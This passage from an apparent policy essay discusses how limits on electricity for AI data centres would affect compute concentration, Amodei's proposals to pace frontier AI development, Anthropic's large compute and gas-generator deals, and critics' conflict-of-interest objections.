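Limiting electricity could give companies that already have data centers and power contracts an advantage over newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed compute contracts counted by AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, says the two companies are on track to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. A power shortage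 would put startups and universities that have to rent their chips at a greater disadvantage.

A freeze would also have drawbacks for the largest companies, because it would block construction of data centers that many of their contracts probably depend on. They could end up with a larger share of a smaller industry. Fewer frontier developers would be easier for a government to monitor, but each would have more power over how AI is used, which lends some support to Jacobin's warning about concentrated wealth.

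### Companies that want a slower pace and more power

Some frontier developers now say that AI should advance more slowly. In September Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably.

None of this is support for a power limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for frontier development as a whole.

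Anthropic has continued to buy computing power and electricity. On 10 June, as Amodei renewed his argument that governments should be able to block dangerous models, investors announced a plan to raise about $35 billion to give the company more than 1 GW of compute (Tech Times, *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal*, 2026). In November, Anthropic took over orders for more than 1.7 GW of gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal (Stan, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, 2026). No AI company had made a larger purchase of power equipment, according to Hong (*Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, 2026).

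Anthropic warned in an SEC filing that access to power could limit its data center expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). Generators that cost about $2 billion per gigawatt are roughly an eighth the price of the GB200 racks they could power.

Critics see a conflict of interest. Karpf notes Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes its rivals to speed up, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this. He still agrees with much of what Amodei wants from legislation.

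A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, since it would fall behind rivals that kept building. Slowing down alone would also be expensive for Anthropic. AIStockWire lists about $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, and some require minimum payments even if the company doesn't use the compute. Anthropic could shift chips from research to serving customers, but it would lose money on any it left idle.
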